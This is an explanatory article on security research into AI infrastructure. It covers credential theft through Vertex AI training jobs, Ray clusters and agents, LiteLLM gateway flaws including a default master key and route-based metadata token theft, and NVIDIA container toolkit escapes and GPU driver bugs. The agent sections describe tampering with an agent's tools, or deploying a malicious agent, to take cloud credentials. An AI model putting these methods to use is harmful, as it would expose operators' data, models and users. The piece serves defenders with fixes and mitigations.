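Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined two of the platform's identities in 2024. In *ModeLeak*, the researchers started with permission only to create a custom training job, which runs whatever container its creator supplies. Google ran the job under the Custom Code Service Agent, and the researchers obtained that account's credentials from the metadata service from inside the job. The account could create storage buckets and read, write to or delete any bucket in the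 project. It could also list all service accounts and access every table in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Someone allowed only to train a model could therefore have copied or deleted data that the project's owner had never shared with them.

The second identity belonged to deployed models. The researchers exported a model, changed its container image, then imported and deployed it, as a company might deploy a malicious model from a public site. Their code then ran inside a separate project that Google manages for the customer. The account it ran under could only read, and attempts to create, change or delete anything in the project's Kubernetes clusters failed.

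Read access was enough to steal models. Google had linked the account to identities in those clusters, so the researchers could look inside them and find the container images of other models deployed from the same customer project. They downloaded the images and then found the models' files in storage buckets. These included adapters, the small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model. Google's web console disabled the export button for such models, but this restriction did not apply to the files.

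The researchers attacked their own test project and reported copying only models that belonged to it. This is strong evidence that an attacker could use one malicious model to steal its owner's other models, but not that the attacker could reach another Google customer's models.

Google fixed both flaws, although Unit 42 gives no details of the changes. The account for deployed models now appears to have limited permissions. In its guide to custom service accounts, Google Cloud tells customers that this account can read a model's own files and that they shouldn't rely on it for anything else. The same guide still lists the Custom Code Service Agent as the default identity for training.

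### From a read-only role to root

*Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, January 2026), a report for the security company XM Cyber, described another way to obtain the Custom Code Service Agent's credentials, through Ray on Vertex AI. This is a managed version of Ray, the framework whose job interface had no authentication for most of its history. Google attached the service agent to the cluster's head node, the machine that coordinates the others.

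The researchers used an account with permission only to list Ray clusters and view their details. Google's read-only Vertex AI Viewer role includes both permissions. A cluster's page in the web console had a link to an interactive shell on the head node. The link worked for this account, and the shell ran commands as root. Through the shell, the researchers could request the service agent's token from the metadata service.

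A viewer could therefore run code on the cluster, and could read and write the project's storage buckets, logs and BigQuery data. For example, an auditor who only needed to list the clusters could have altered their training data.

The service agent's role included permission to request tokens for other service accounts, which might have given the attacker control of much more of the project. Shparaga and Hasson tried this and found that the token's scopes blocked operations on identities and permissions, so the attacker could do less damage than the role alone would suggest.

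XM Cyber's other finding concerned Agent Engine, a service that runs AI agents, which are programs that let a language model use tools. An attacker with permission to update an existing agent could replace one of its tools, such as a currency converter, with a version that contained malicious code. The code would run the next time anyone used the tool, and could obtain the credentials of the agent's default identity, the Reasoning Engine Service Agent. That identity could read users' chat sessions, the memories that agents had stored about them, and files in the project's buckets.

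The attacker needed only permission to update an agent, not permission to write to the company's storage. Updating an agent involves uploading its code to a bucket, and the researchers found that Google would accept a public bucket from any account.

Shparaga and Hasson call both attacks confused deputies. The comparison with Hardy's compiler fits, since Vertex AI has broad authority of its own and uses it to run a user's code. These cases are more serious because an attacker on Vertex AI obtains the token itself and can choose what to do with it until it expires, whereas the Tymshare user could only choose a file for the compiler to overwrite.

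### An agent that could read every bucket

Unit 42's *Double Agents* (March 2026) describes obtaining the Reasoning Engine Service Agent's credentials by deploying a new agent instead of altering an existing one. The researchers wrote an agent with Google's development kit and gave it a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service. Any call to the agent then returned them. The credentials let the researchers read all the data in every storage bucket in the project.

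The attacker here could be a developer with permission to deploy agents, or a stranger who publishes a useful-looking agent and waits for a developer to deploy it, as with a malicious model file. The researchers deployed the agent themselves in a controlled environment, so their work shows what such an agent could take but not how often anyone deploys one.

The same credentials also gave access to some of Google's own resources. The researchers downloaded private container images that form the core of the agent service, which ordinary customer accounts could not open. They could also list other restricted images they had not known existed. In the Google-managed project that ran their agent, they found a build file that named more internal buckets, but they lacked permission to open the one they tried.

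Changing the images would be much more dangerous than copying them, because an attacker who could replace a production image might run code in the agents of every customer who used it. Unit 42 raised this risk with Google, whose security team said that controls nobody can override prevent the service agent from altering production images. This assurance is not based on an attempted attack, but it is consistent with the read access that the researchers observed.

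The token's very broad scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit them. The researchers did not gain access to anyone's email, because the service agent has no permissions in Google Workspace by default. XM Cyber had found the reverse on the Ray cluster, where the role was broad but the scopes limited the damage. Unit 42 still reasonably considers the token's scopes a weakness, because they would not restrict the agent if an administrator later gave it access to Workspace.

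### Intended behaviour and present defaults

When XM Cyber reported its findings, Google replied that the services were "working as intended" and passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was needed. After Unit 42's report, Google revised its documentation to explain which accounts and resources Vertex AI uses, and recommended that customers supply their own service account for each agent. It had also changed how its development kit deploys agents, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work.

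Google's position is easier to defend for agents than for Ray. Updating an agent means supplying code for it to run, so anyone with that permission should expect the code to have the agent's access. Customers can also limit that access by choosing an account with fewer permissions. But an administrator wouldn't expect a role called Viewer to provide a root shell on a Ray cluster. Documenting the service agent's permissions doesn't justify this, because an administrator giving the role to an auditor would have no reason to look them up.

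It is unclear whether an account with only the Viewer role can still open the shell. Google Cloud's *Create a Ray cluster on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* states that people need at least the platform's user role to access a cluster, but this statement is about the public endpoint that programs connect to, whereas XM Cyber used a link in the web console. Customers can test this with an account that has only the Viewer role.

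Google's documentation from the second half of 2026 shows that customers still have to choose the narrower option themselves. The table lists the default identity for each kind of workload.

| Workload | Default identity | What a customer can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Custom training job | Custom Code Service Agent | A custom service account for each job |
| Ray cluster | Custom Code Service Agent | A custom service account for the cluster |
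| AI agent | Reasoning Engine Service Agent, which agents in the project share | A custom service account or an identity for each agent |
| Deployed custom model | A Google-managed account that can read the model's files | A custom service account |
| Batch inference | The platform's service agent, for BigQuery and storage | No alternative for that access |

Google now warns customers in Google Cloud's *REST Resource* that the agents in a project share one service account, the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, unless someone gives them another identity. Anyone who can deploy or update an agent can therefore use every permission and secret that the account holds. If one team lets the account read a database password for its own agent, another team's developers can read the password too. Google Cloud's *Service agents* confirms that the account receives its role on the whole project.

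A custom service account solves this by giving each workload only the access it needs. In the ModeLeak test, permission to create a job was enough to use the service agent. Using a custom account generally also requires permission to act as that account, so an administrator can decide who may use each one. However, Google allows at most 20 custom accounts per project, region and service, so a large organisation may have to share accounts between jobs or divide its work into more projects.

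Agent Identity, a newer alternative for agents, gives each agent its own identity. By default, the agent can use models and its own logs, sessions and memories, and the customer grants anything further. Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains that a certificate ties each token to the environment where the agent runs. If an attacker copies the token to another machine, Google's services reject it. This would stop the most convenient part of the attacks that XM Cyber and Unit 42 demonstrated, which was taking credentials and using them elsewhere.

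Tying the token to the agent's environment would not stop malicious code that stays inside the agent and uses the token there. Google warns that anyone with permission to update such an agent can run code under its identity. But that code could reach only one agent's data instead of every bucket in the project. Customers can switch off this protection, for instance to let agents share tokens, though Google strongly discourages it.

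Google may have kept these defaults because they let new jobs and agents work immediately, which is also why administrators grant wide storage access. Google treats security as a shared responsibility, and Google Cloud's *Set up for Ray on Agent Platform* repeats the advice of Ray's makers to run trusted code on trusted networks. That advice doesn't protect a company from its own users, who could become root with only viewer access.

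Google does not automatically upgrade existing Ray clusters when it improves the service, because this would interrupt running work. It recommends that customers delete and recreate them at least every 30 days. A company that created a cluster with the default identity also has to explicitly choose a different one.

AWS and Microsoft's Azure work similarly. AWS attaches a role to a machine, Azure attaches a managed identity, and both issue tokens through a metadata service. On AWS, a user who assigns a role to a new machine or job also needs a separate permission to pass on that role, which resembles Google's check for custom accounts. This requirement limits who can choose a powerful identity, but it doesn't help once an attacker runs code on a machine that already has one.

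### LiteLLM gateways with a default key

LiteLLM, which runs on any of these clouds, concentrates many credentials in one program. It is an open-source gateway that lets a company send requests to more than 100 language model providers and manage its keys, budgets and usage. The gateway may hold a paid key for each provider, and all the company's prompts and answers pass through it. Wiz's data suggest that about a third of cloud environments contain a copy.

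An administrator controls a LiteLLM gateway with a master key. In *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026), Wiz reports a scan of 3,074 gateways that were open to the internet, of which 9.6 percent accepted the default master key or required no authentication. *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (Expert Insights, 2026) adds that the scan took place in February 2026 and found 294 such gateways. Of these, 191 required no key, and the other 103 accepted the default key that LiteLLM's makers use in their installation files and quickstart guides.

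The scan gives only a rough count of the companies an attacker could have harmed. Some of the 294 gateways may have been experiments with nothing valuable behind them. The scan also covers only publicly reachable gateways, not those on internal networks, where operators may have been even less careful about the key. It does show that some real deployments still use a well-known default key.

Anyone with the master key is an administrator, and on older versions an administrator could become root inside the gateway's container. LiteLLM lets administrators write guardrails, which are checks on prompts and answers, as Python code. It placed this code in a sandbox and looked for forbidden patterns when an administrator tested a guardrail, but ran the code immediately, without either protection, when the administrator registered the guardrail for use. The developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-59821,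 in version 1.82.0 in February.

The flaw was much more serious on gateways without a master key. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026), LiteLLM could treat any caller there as an administrator. Callers with no privileges could then carry out an attack that should have required the highest privileges. The developers changed this behaviour at the same time, but upgrading does not replace a default key that an operator has left in place.

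An attacker with administrator access can also steal cloud credentials through the gateway without running code on it. Administrators can create routes that forward requests to another web address, and LiteLLM does not check whether that address is internal. An attacker could create a route to the cloud's metadata service. Because the request would come from the gateway's machine, the service would return a token for the account that machine uses.

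AWS designed the second version of its metadata service partly to prevent such attacks. A program must first obtain a session token and then include it in a header, which a server tricked into fetching an address usually can't do. LiteLLM forwards the caller's headers, so according to Expert Insights the protection fails. Wiz did not classify the route as a vulnerability, because administrators are supposed to be trusted and the feature is meant to connect to other services, so it has no CVE or patch. An operator can still limit the damage by changing the key and giving the gateway's machine an account with few permissions.

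An ordinary user of a gateway could also become an administrator. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes two missing checks that made this possible. When users created keys, LiteLLM saved whatever permissions they asked for, including access to administrator-only functions (CVE-2026-47101). One of those functions updated users' details, and it let callers change their own role (CVE-2026-47102). A default user could use the first flaw to reach the second and promote themselves. These were coding bugs, unlike the default key, but either route gave the attacker the administrator role and all its permissions.

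Attackers are known to have used a different LiteLLM flaw. LiteLLM supports the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools such as databases and code repositories. Some users log in to these tools with a token from an outside service, which LiteLLM can't verify. When a token failed LiteLLM's own check, the gateway treated it as one of these outside tokens and opened a session, even if the token was complete nonsense.

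This flaw, CVE-2026-59822, gave the attacker access to the tools that a company had opened to all its users. It did not give the attacker an administrator's permissions, so it could not lead to the guardrail flaw. LiteLLM's documentation recommends opening only low-risk tools to all users, such as calendars and internal knowledge bases, but these may still contain a lot of confidential information. If a company had opened a database tool to all users, the attacker could run queries through it.

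The developers fixed the flaw in version 1.84.0 in April. On 7 July, ten weeks after the fix, Wiz saw attackers exploiting the flaw against honeypots, which are decoy servers set up to observe attacks. The CVE entry appeared a day later, so operators who waited for it before upgrading would have been too late for the first attacks. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that the attackers then looked for the gateways' keys, cloud permissions and internal connections. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September.

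## Escaping a container through the GPU container toolkit

An attacker who can start jobs on a cluster can often run a container on the same machine as somebody else's model. Unless the operator has added another barrier, only the container boundary separates the attacker from the model. Researchers have repeatedly broken through that boundary on machines with NVIDIA GPUs by exploiting flaws in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, the software that gives containers access to the GPU.

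### What a container isolates

The kernel uses namespaces to limit what a container's processes can see, giving them their own process list, network connections and file tree. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time they can use, and which devices they can open. Capabilities divide root's powers into separate permissions, such as changing network settings or loading code into the kernel, so a process can be root inside its container and still lack most of root's powers over the machine.

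All the containers on a machine share its kernel, so one kernel bug can defeat the isolation of all of them. In June 2026, CISA warned that attackers were exploiting CVE-2022-0492, a kernel flaw that had been public for four years, according to *容器逃逸*, a page on container escapes from the Taiwanese news site iThome.

NVIDIA and Wiz call the machine that runs the containers the host, although in a cloud it is often a guest.

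### How a GPU gets into a container

Programs send work to a GPU through device files, which pass requests to the kernel driver. *Container NVIDIA GPU* by ssup2 shows a control group that gives a container access to seven of these files, one for each of four GPUs and three for functions the GPUs share.

A program also needs the driver's libraries, which must match the machine's kernel driver. Whoever builds a container image, the package of files and settings from which a container starts, can't know which driver version the machine will have. The toolkit therefore adds the machine's own driver libraries to each container as it starts. Newsom notes in *NVIDIA Container Toolkit* that one installed driver can then serve every image.

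A container doesn't have permission to add these files itself, so a privileged program outside it does the work. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* and Wiz describe the traditional sequence:

1. A user asks Docker or Kubernetes for a container. The request eventually goes to runc, the program that creates containers.
2. The toolkit intercepts the request and adds a hook, which is a program that runc must run at a certain point during start-up.
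3. runc sets up the container's namespaces and control groups, then runs the hook.
4. The hook works out which GPUs the container should get. It mounts their device files and the driver libraries, which means making them appear inside the container's file tree.
5. runc applies the remaining restrictions and starts the container's own program.

The fourth step is risky because the hook has the machine's permissions but works among files that the image's author chose, and some of the container's restrictions are not yet in force. An attacker may not need to run any code in the container at this point, because a carefully arranged set of files can be enough to mislead the hook, making it a confused deputy.

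### CVE-2024-0132: a path that changed after the check

The first of the three major flaws was in a compatibility feature for images that include newer CUDA libraries than the machine's driver came with. CUDA is NVIDIA's software for running general-purpose programs on GPUs. The toolkit looked for these libraries in one directory of the image and mounted them where programs would find them.

An attacker might put a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, in that directory and point it outside the container. The toolkit guarded against this by working out where each path led, but it did this for all the paths at the start, then mounted them one at a time without checking again.

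Wiz built an image in which the toolkit's first mount replaced the contents of the directory used by the second. This replaced a harmless file on the toolkit's list with a link leading out of the container. The toolkit followed the link and mounted the machine's entire file system inside the attacker's container. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, but Wiz's exploit did not depend on lucky timing because the toolkit's own first mount made the change.

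The attacker could only read the mounted files, but that would be enough to copy any weights or credentials on the disk. To gain full control, Wiz used the socket through which Docker receives commands. A read-only mount prevents changes to files but not connections to a socket. Wiz used the socket to start a second container with full privileges, which could write to the whole machine. Trend Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* quotes Docker's security team as saying that anyone with access to this interface "effectively holds root-level privileges on the host".

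Wiz reported the flaw on 1 September 2024, and NVIDIA released a fix that month. The researchers had found that the attack worked at several cloud providers. At some of them, an attacker could use it to take over a whole Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers. It also exposed files on the host machine to containers running under gVisor, a stricter sandbox that many operators use for untrusted code.

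### CVE-2025-23359: the incomplete fix

BeyondMachines' *Nvidia reports critical flaw in Container Toolkit allowing attackers to escape containers* lists version 1.16.2 as the fix. That version restricted mounts whose source was a symbolic link. Yupeng (2025), in *CVE-2025-23359*, explains that an attacker could bypass the restriction by using a storage volume shared between containers and exploiting a race condition, which requires changing a file at just the right moment. Trend Micro describes an attack with two malicious images that share a volume.

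The bypass again let an attacker mount any of the machine's directories as read-only and then use the same kind of socket to become root. But the attack was harder to carry out. NVIDIA rated its complexity as high and gave the flaw a score of 8.3, compared with 9.0 for the original.

Wiz says that NVIDIA's security team noticed the first patch was incomplete, and that Wiz delayed publishing the technical details for that reason. Trend Micro also found the problem while reviewing the patch, and Yupeng credits Lei Wang, a researcher at Huawei. Attackers could probably also have found it during the months when customers believed they had fixed the flaw.

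In version 1.17.4, released in February 2025, NVIDIA took the safer approach of stopping the toolkit from mounting an image's CUDA libraries by default, rather than adding another check. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23359* (2025) warns that this may affect programs that relied on the feature. Customers can turn the feature back on, but this also brings back the vulnerability.

### CVE-2025-23266: settings that the hook inherited

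NVIDIA's *Release Notes* show that the next version, 1.17.5, restored the compatibility feature through a new hook, which did not have the old flaw but had a different vulnerability.

Besides files, an image contains environment variables, named settings that programs read when they start. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the new hook inherited the image's variables by default, and NVIDIA had not prevented this. Linux has a standard variable that makes a program load an extra library before it does anything else. The hook also ran with the container's file tree as its working directory, so an attacker could put a malicious library in the image and point the variable to it. When someone started the container, the hook loaded the library and ran the attacker's code as root on the machine.

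Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) gives the same cause, that environment variables are not properly restricted before the hook starts. The attack did not rely on a race condition or memory error, and Wiz defined its container image in three lines. Wiz reported the flaw through the Pwn2Own contest in May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July.

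NVIDIA scored the flaw 9.0, while the OpenShift AI flaw scored 9.9. The two have the same ratings except for the attack vector, which NVIDIA rated as an adjacent network instead of any network. The difference helps little in deciding which machines to patch first. Wiz advises operators to disregard whether a machine is reachable from the internet, because the attack arrives inside an image. Machines that run public images or images from outside customers are the most urgent to patch.

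MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) lists toolkit versions up to 1.17.7 as affected, and 1.17.8 contains the fix. Sources differ on which version fixes the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster. NVIDIA's entry in the MITRE record lists versions up to 25.3.0 as affected, and The Hacker News gives 25.3.1 as the fixed version. However, Wiz lists 25.3.1 as affected, and GitLab's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) recommends 25.3.2. Given this disagreement, administrators can install 25.3.2 or later to be safe. Those who could not upgrade immediately could disable the compatibility hook.

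NVIDIA's release notes for toolkit 1.17.8 do not mention the flaw. They list a new debugging variable for hooks, which may be the fix, since a hook with its own variables may no longer inherit the image's. An administrator relying on the notes would have had no reason to upgrade quickly.

The Hacker News reports Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37 percent of cloud environments, without giving its basis. Wiz sells software that scans its customers' clouds for vulnerable copies of the toolkit, so the estimate probably describes those customers rather than cloud users in general. *Nvidia Container Vulnerability Allowing Complete Host Takeover Affects 35% of Cloud Environments* (Apostol, 2024) gives a figure of 35 percent for the 2024 flaw. Both numbers are better evidence of how common the toolkit is than of how many companies a stranger could attack. They may include companies that run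 only images they built themselves, in which case an attacker would first have to tamper with one of those images.

### What root on the machine exposes

If another tenant is serving a model on the machine, an attacker with root can copy its weights and read users' prompts as they arrive. Encrypting the weights on disk does not prevent this, because the server has to decrypt them to run the model. After Wiz escaped a container in 2024, it could also monitor network traffic and inspect running processes.

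The attacker can also change the tenant's training data or replace its model with an altered copy, which could remain in use long after the operator has fixed the toolkit.

An attacker with root on the host can also collect the service account tokens in the other containers. On a machine with 20 containers, the attacker may obtain 20 sets of permissions, possibly including those of the cluster's management software. This is a likely route from one compromised machine to control of a whole cluster.

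There is no public evidence that attackers have used the three toolkit flaws. CISA listed no exploitation of CVE-2025-23266 when it assessed the flaw the day after Wiz published its research. For CVE-2025-23359, CISA noted only that demonstration code existed.

### Escapes disclosed in 2026

NVIDIA disclosed another time-of-check to time-of-use flaw in the toolkit on 1 July 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* describes it as a race condition that could let an attacker run code and gain privileges. NVIDIA has not published how the flaw works, but its score of 8.5 includes a changed scope, which suggests that the harm extends beyond the container. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists no known exploitation as of 13 November and no fixed version, though Red Hat says version 1.19.1 fixes the flaw.

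| Flaw | What misled the toolkit | Last affected toolkit | First fixed toolkit | Last affected GPU Operator | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | A path that changed between mounts | 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 | 24.6.1 | 9.0 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | A shared volume and a race | 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 | 24.9.1 | 8.3 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | The image's environment variables | 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 | 25.3.0, or 25.3.1 according to Wiz | 9.0 |
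| CVE-2026-24260 | A race, details unpublished | 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 | 26.3.1 | 8.5 |

Containers without GPUs have similar problems because runc also handles files that an attacker can control. CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) describes three escapes disclosed in November 2025. In one, runc covered sensitive kernel settings with an empty device file to hide them. An attacker who replaced that file with a symbolic link could make runc expose a writable kernel setting instead, and use it to escape the container or crash the machine.

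A runc flaw from June 2026, CVE-2026-41579, is much more limited. According to Openwall (2026), a malicious image could make runc delete files with one particular name on the machine, or create a fixed set of links in a directory of the attacker's choice. Docker prepares images in a way that blocks the attack, but Podman, an alternative to Docker, lacks this protection. The developers of crun, which does the same job as runc, had recently fixed a somewhat similar flaw. NVD's *CVE-2026-41579 Detail* lists runc 1.3.6 among the fixed versions.

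### Newer ways to attach a GPU

The Container Device Interface (CDI) is a newer standard for attaching devices to containers. A CDI file lists the devices, libraries and other changes a container needs, and the container software applies them. The toolkit has used CDI by default since version 1.18.0, and NVIDIA has deprecated the older method.

CDI avoids the code behind the first two flaws, so its users were safe from both, but it does not remove the hooks. According to NVIDIA's description of the CDI hook program, the container software may still run tools that prepare the file system before the container starts, for example by creating symbolic links and updating the container's index of libraries. Before version 1.17.5, CVE-2025-23266 affected CDI users but not yet those who used the older method.

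NVIDIA has made the hooks safer in other ways. Since version 1.17.7, the hook that updates the library index has run in isolated namespaces, which should limit what an attacker gains by manipulating it. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 1.20.0 lets operators switch off individual hooks in the default mode and adds a hook that hides unassigned GPUs from graphics programs. By switching off hooks, operators can reduce the privileged code that runs at start-up, but most GPU containers will probably still need some.

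### How far to rely on containers

Wiz concludes that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and should not be the only thing that separates tenants. Wiz sells cloud security products and benefits when companies worry about such flaws, but the toolkit's history supports its conclusion. NVIDIA disclosed five of these flaws in less than two years, including CVE-2024-0134, which let symbolic links end up outside the container. The second flaw resulted from a failed fix for the first, and a replacement for the feature behind both flaws exposed many more users to the third.

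Companies still have good reasons to use containers. A data scientist can build an image once and run it on any machine with a suitable driver, and an administrator can update that driver for everyone at once. Containers also start quickly because they do not boot a kernel, and jobs can share a machine's memory without each being assigned a fixed amount.

Most of these benefits do not require the container to be a security boundary. A cloud provider can give each customer a separate virtual machine and run that customer's containers inside it. This costs more because customers who could have shared a GPU now each need their own GPU or a vGPU, which is a share of a physical GPU that appears to the virtual machine as its own device. The extra cost is justified for a service that runs strangers' images. A patched toolkit may be enough for teams within one company that build their own images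 and could tolerate having their data exposed to each other.

Virtual machine isolation can fail too, as with the October 2026 kernel flaw described in The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026). But an attacker who starts in a container inside a virtual machine would need a second flaw to reach another customer.

Even a flawless toolkit would leave the kernel driver exposed to every GPU container. On 6 December 2026, the South Korean provider NHN Cloud disclosed that attackers had used flaws in NVIDIA's driver to breach containers and a hypervisor, according to ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026).

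## Flaws in the GPU kernel driver

An attacker who exploits a flaw in the kernel driver may be able to become root on the machine, because the driver has the kernel's permissions.

### From a CUDA program to the kernel

A CUDA program first calls NVIDIA's libraries, which run inside the program's process with the same permissions. The libraries pass requests to the kernel driver. Lin and colleagues explain that the driver allocates GPU memory, submits work, switches between programs and manages data transfers.

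The other two parts are on the card. The GPU System Processor is the small processor that runs the card's firmware. The memory-management unit checks every address that GPU code uses against the driver's page tables.

A request for GPU memory shows how these parts work together. The first three steps follow the order of a trace in *Moneta*, a 2025 GPU driver testing project by Jung, Jang and colleagues.

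1. The program asks a CUDA library for memory. The library opens a control file, which the machine's GPUs share, and then the device file of one GPU.
2. The library tells the driver that the two open files belong together.
3. The library fills in a data structure and sends it to the driver with a number for the operation it wants. Untrusted values enter the kernel at this point. They can include sizes, memory addresses, option flags and handles, which are numbers that identify existing objects, such as a GPU or a block of memory.
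4. The kernel driver has to check these values and whether the caller may use the objects. It then reserves the memory and updates the page tables.
5. The program runs its code on the GPU, and the memory-management unit checks each access.

The libraries normally send well-formed requests, but they can't protect the kernel because an attacker can bypass them. Quarkslab, a French security company, found that ordinary users can send the driver most types of request, and that NVIDIA's published source code contains enough information to do so without the libraries. An attacker can also choose the order and timing of requests, for example by deleting an object in one request while another is still using it. The driver also accepts some data that the GPU writes, and Lin and colleagues exploited this.

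### Missing and mishandled permissions

In CVE-2026-24190, the driver gave users improper access to GPU resources. NVIDIA's record of the flaw (MITRE, 2026) gives the cause as missing authorisation, meaning that the driver did not check whether the user had permission. The flaw affected Windows and Linux and has a score of 7.8. NVIDIA maintains several driver branches in parallel, and the fixed Linux versions are 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01. NVIDIA credits Sihyun Roh and Byoungyoung Lee of Seoul National University with the discovery. CISA knew of no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in May 2026.

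NVIDIA did not explain which check was missing. LevelBlue's *Reversing NVIDIA’s CVE-2026-24190* tries to identify it by comparing a Windows driver from just before the fix with one that contains it. LevelBlue, a security company, examined 35 functions and found security fixes in 19. In 14 request handlers, the old driver began processing a request's contents before checking that the request was valid. The new driver first checks for a fixed value and rejects any request without it.

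LevelBlue describes this value as a way to authenticate requests, but any program can include a fixed value, so it can only filter out malformed requests. The changes are also hard to match to individual CVEs because NVIDIA fixed more than a dozen flaws in the same update. LevelBlue links another change, a stricter check that an object is ready for use and not about to be deleted, to CVE-2026-24190. That change seems more likely to prevent a memory error than to add a missing permission check.

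CVE-2026-24194 affects only Linux. stack.watch's *Privilege Escalation via Improper Permission in NVIDIA Display Driver (Linux)* (2026) classifies it as a failure to preserve permissions. Software with this kind of flaw copies, restores or shares an object but gives the result looser permissions than it should have. For example, a program might share a block of memory as read-only, but the recipient could still write to it. NVIDIA has not said which objects were affected. The same three Linux versions contain the fix.

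On 7 December 2026, NVIDIA published CVE-2026-65152, another permissions flaw in the Linux kernel driver. Schock (2026) explains in *NVIDIA-Linux-Treiber* that the driver checks permissions incorrectly. A local user without administrator rights can therefore alter memory that is shared with the host and should be read-only. The user needs access to the GPU's device files, and every GPU container has this access.

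The harm depends on what the memory contains. secualive.jp (2026) lists a similar flaw in another GPU driver, CVE-2026-21733, which let an ordinary user write to read-only memory and files. If one of those files was a program that root runs, the attacker could change it and gain root access the next time it ran. NVIDIA has not said whether CVE-2026-65152 also exposes files, but it lists code execution and privilege escalation among the possible effects.

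The December flaw scores 8.8, one point higher than CVE-2026-24190. The extra point almost certainly comes from a changed scope, because a local flaw that requires an ordinary account scores at most 7.8 if the scope is unchanged. NVIDIA credits Eric Daniels of Modal, a company that rents out GPU computing. The flaw most threatens companies like Modal, because their customers bring their own code.

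### Three kinds of memory error

Many of the driver's other flaws are memory errors. In a use after free, the driver releases memory but keeps a pointer to it. The kernel then reuses the memory, and the driver treats the new contents as if they were the old ones. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* reports that the most severe flaw in NVIDIA's May 2026 bulletin, CVE-2026-24187, was a use after free with a score of 8.8.

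An integer overflow happens when the result of a calculation is too large for the space reserved for it and wraps round, often to a small number. If a user asks for an enormous number of items, a driver with this flaw might calculate a tiny total size, reserve that much memory and then write far more. *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms* (Underhill, 2026) describes two integer overflows that NVIDIA fixed in January. CVE-2025-33219 was in the Linux kernel module and CVE-2025-33218 was in the Windows driver. Both have a severity score of 7.8.

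An integer overflow can lead to an out-of-bounds write, as in llama.cpp's RPC server. A limit that is slightly too high can also cause one, which is how LevelBlue explains CVE-2026-24193. NVIDIA fixed that flaw by lowering the limit to match the size of the structure. An older NVIDIA bulletin, which Vulners reproduces, describes a simpler mistake in which the Windows driver used a user-supplied number as an index into an internal array without checking it.

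### How a memory error can lead to root

Quarkslab studied the open-source version of the driver's Linux kernel modules. NVIDIA began publishing these in 2022 and has recommended them for consumer and server GPUs since 2024. The researchers tested the driver's memory requests by hand and found two flaws that an ordinary user could combine.

1. The attacker asks the driver to map a type of memory that does not belong to any GPU. The driver tries to use the memory's GPU anyway, follows an empty pointer and crashes (CVE-2025-23300). The kernel kills the attacker's process, but the machine keeps running.
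2. The driver had added a temporary record of the request to a shared list and would normally have removed it at the end. The record was stored in memory that the kernel frees when the process dies, so the list now points to freed memory (CVE-2025-23280).
3. The attacker gets the kernel to reuse that memory for a buffer that the attacker's own program can write to, and puts forged records in it.
4. The driver consults the list again when a program opens the GPU's device file. The forged records make it reveal where the kernel keeps certain data, and then write to a place the attacker has chosen. The attacker builds on this to read and write kernel memory.

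Quarkslab's demonstration ended there, but becoming root from that point is usually straightforward. The kernel keeps a record in memory of which user owns each process, and an attacker who can change this record can make their own process belong to root.

The attack would be harder on a cluster. Quarkslab tested it on a laptop and used the webcam's buffers in the third step. Servers rarely have webcams, so an attacker would need another suitable kind of buffer. The timing was also delicate. After the first crash, most new requests to the driver would hang, and an administrator would probably notice that jobs on the machine had stopped.

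NVIDIA fixed both flaws in October 2025. The driver now skips operations that need a GPU when the memory has no GPU associated with it. NVIDIA also wrote a safer way to store the temporary records, but Quarkslab found that only one function seemed to use it and warned that others might still leave a dangling record if a different bug made them crash, although it had not tested this.

Other researchers have continued to find flaws in the open modules. According to Schock, they published two, NvRoot and ForgePtr, in November 2026. Opening the code helps both attackers and defenders. Outsiders can check whether a fix is complete, as Quarkslab did, but this is harder with the firmware and NVIDIA's user-level libraries, which are still closed.

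### The bulletins of 2026

NVIDIA publishes driver flaws in numbered security bulletins. Bulletin 5861, from 30 September 2026, was by far the largest of the four in the table. Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026) reports that the bulletin listed 98 flaws in the display driver, NVIDIA's name for the whole driver package, including the parts used for computing. NVIDIA rated 63 of these high severity and 35 medium. The flaws were in the kernel driver, the firmware and other parts, and included all three kinds of memory error as well as faulty access controls.

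| Bulletin | Flaws | Most severe driver flaw | Fixed Linux versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | At least 3 in the driver | High, 7.8 | Updates to R590, R580, R570 and R535 |
| May (5821) | 14 or 15, including vGPU software | High, 8.8 | 595.71.05, 580.159.03, 535.309.01 |
| September (5861) | 98 in the driver, 16 in vGPU software | High | 615.71.09, among others |
| December (5950) | 1 | High, 8.8 | 620.73.04, 595.112.13, 580.196.11 |

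For Tesla data-centre cards on the newest branch, R620, NVIDIA lists 620.70.10 as the version that fixes the December flaw.

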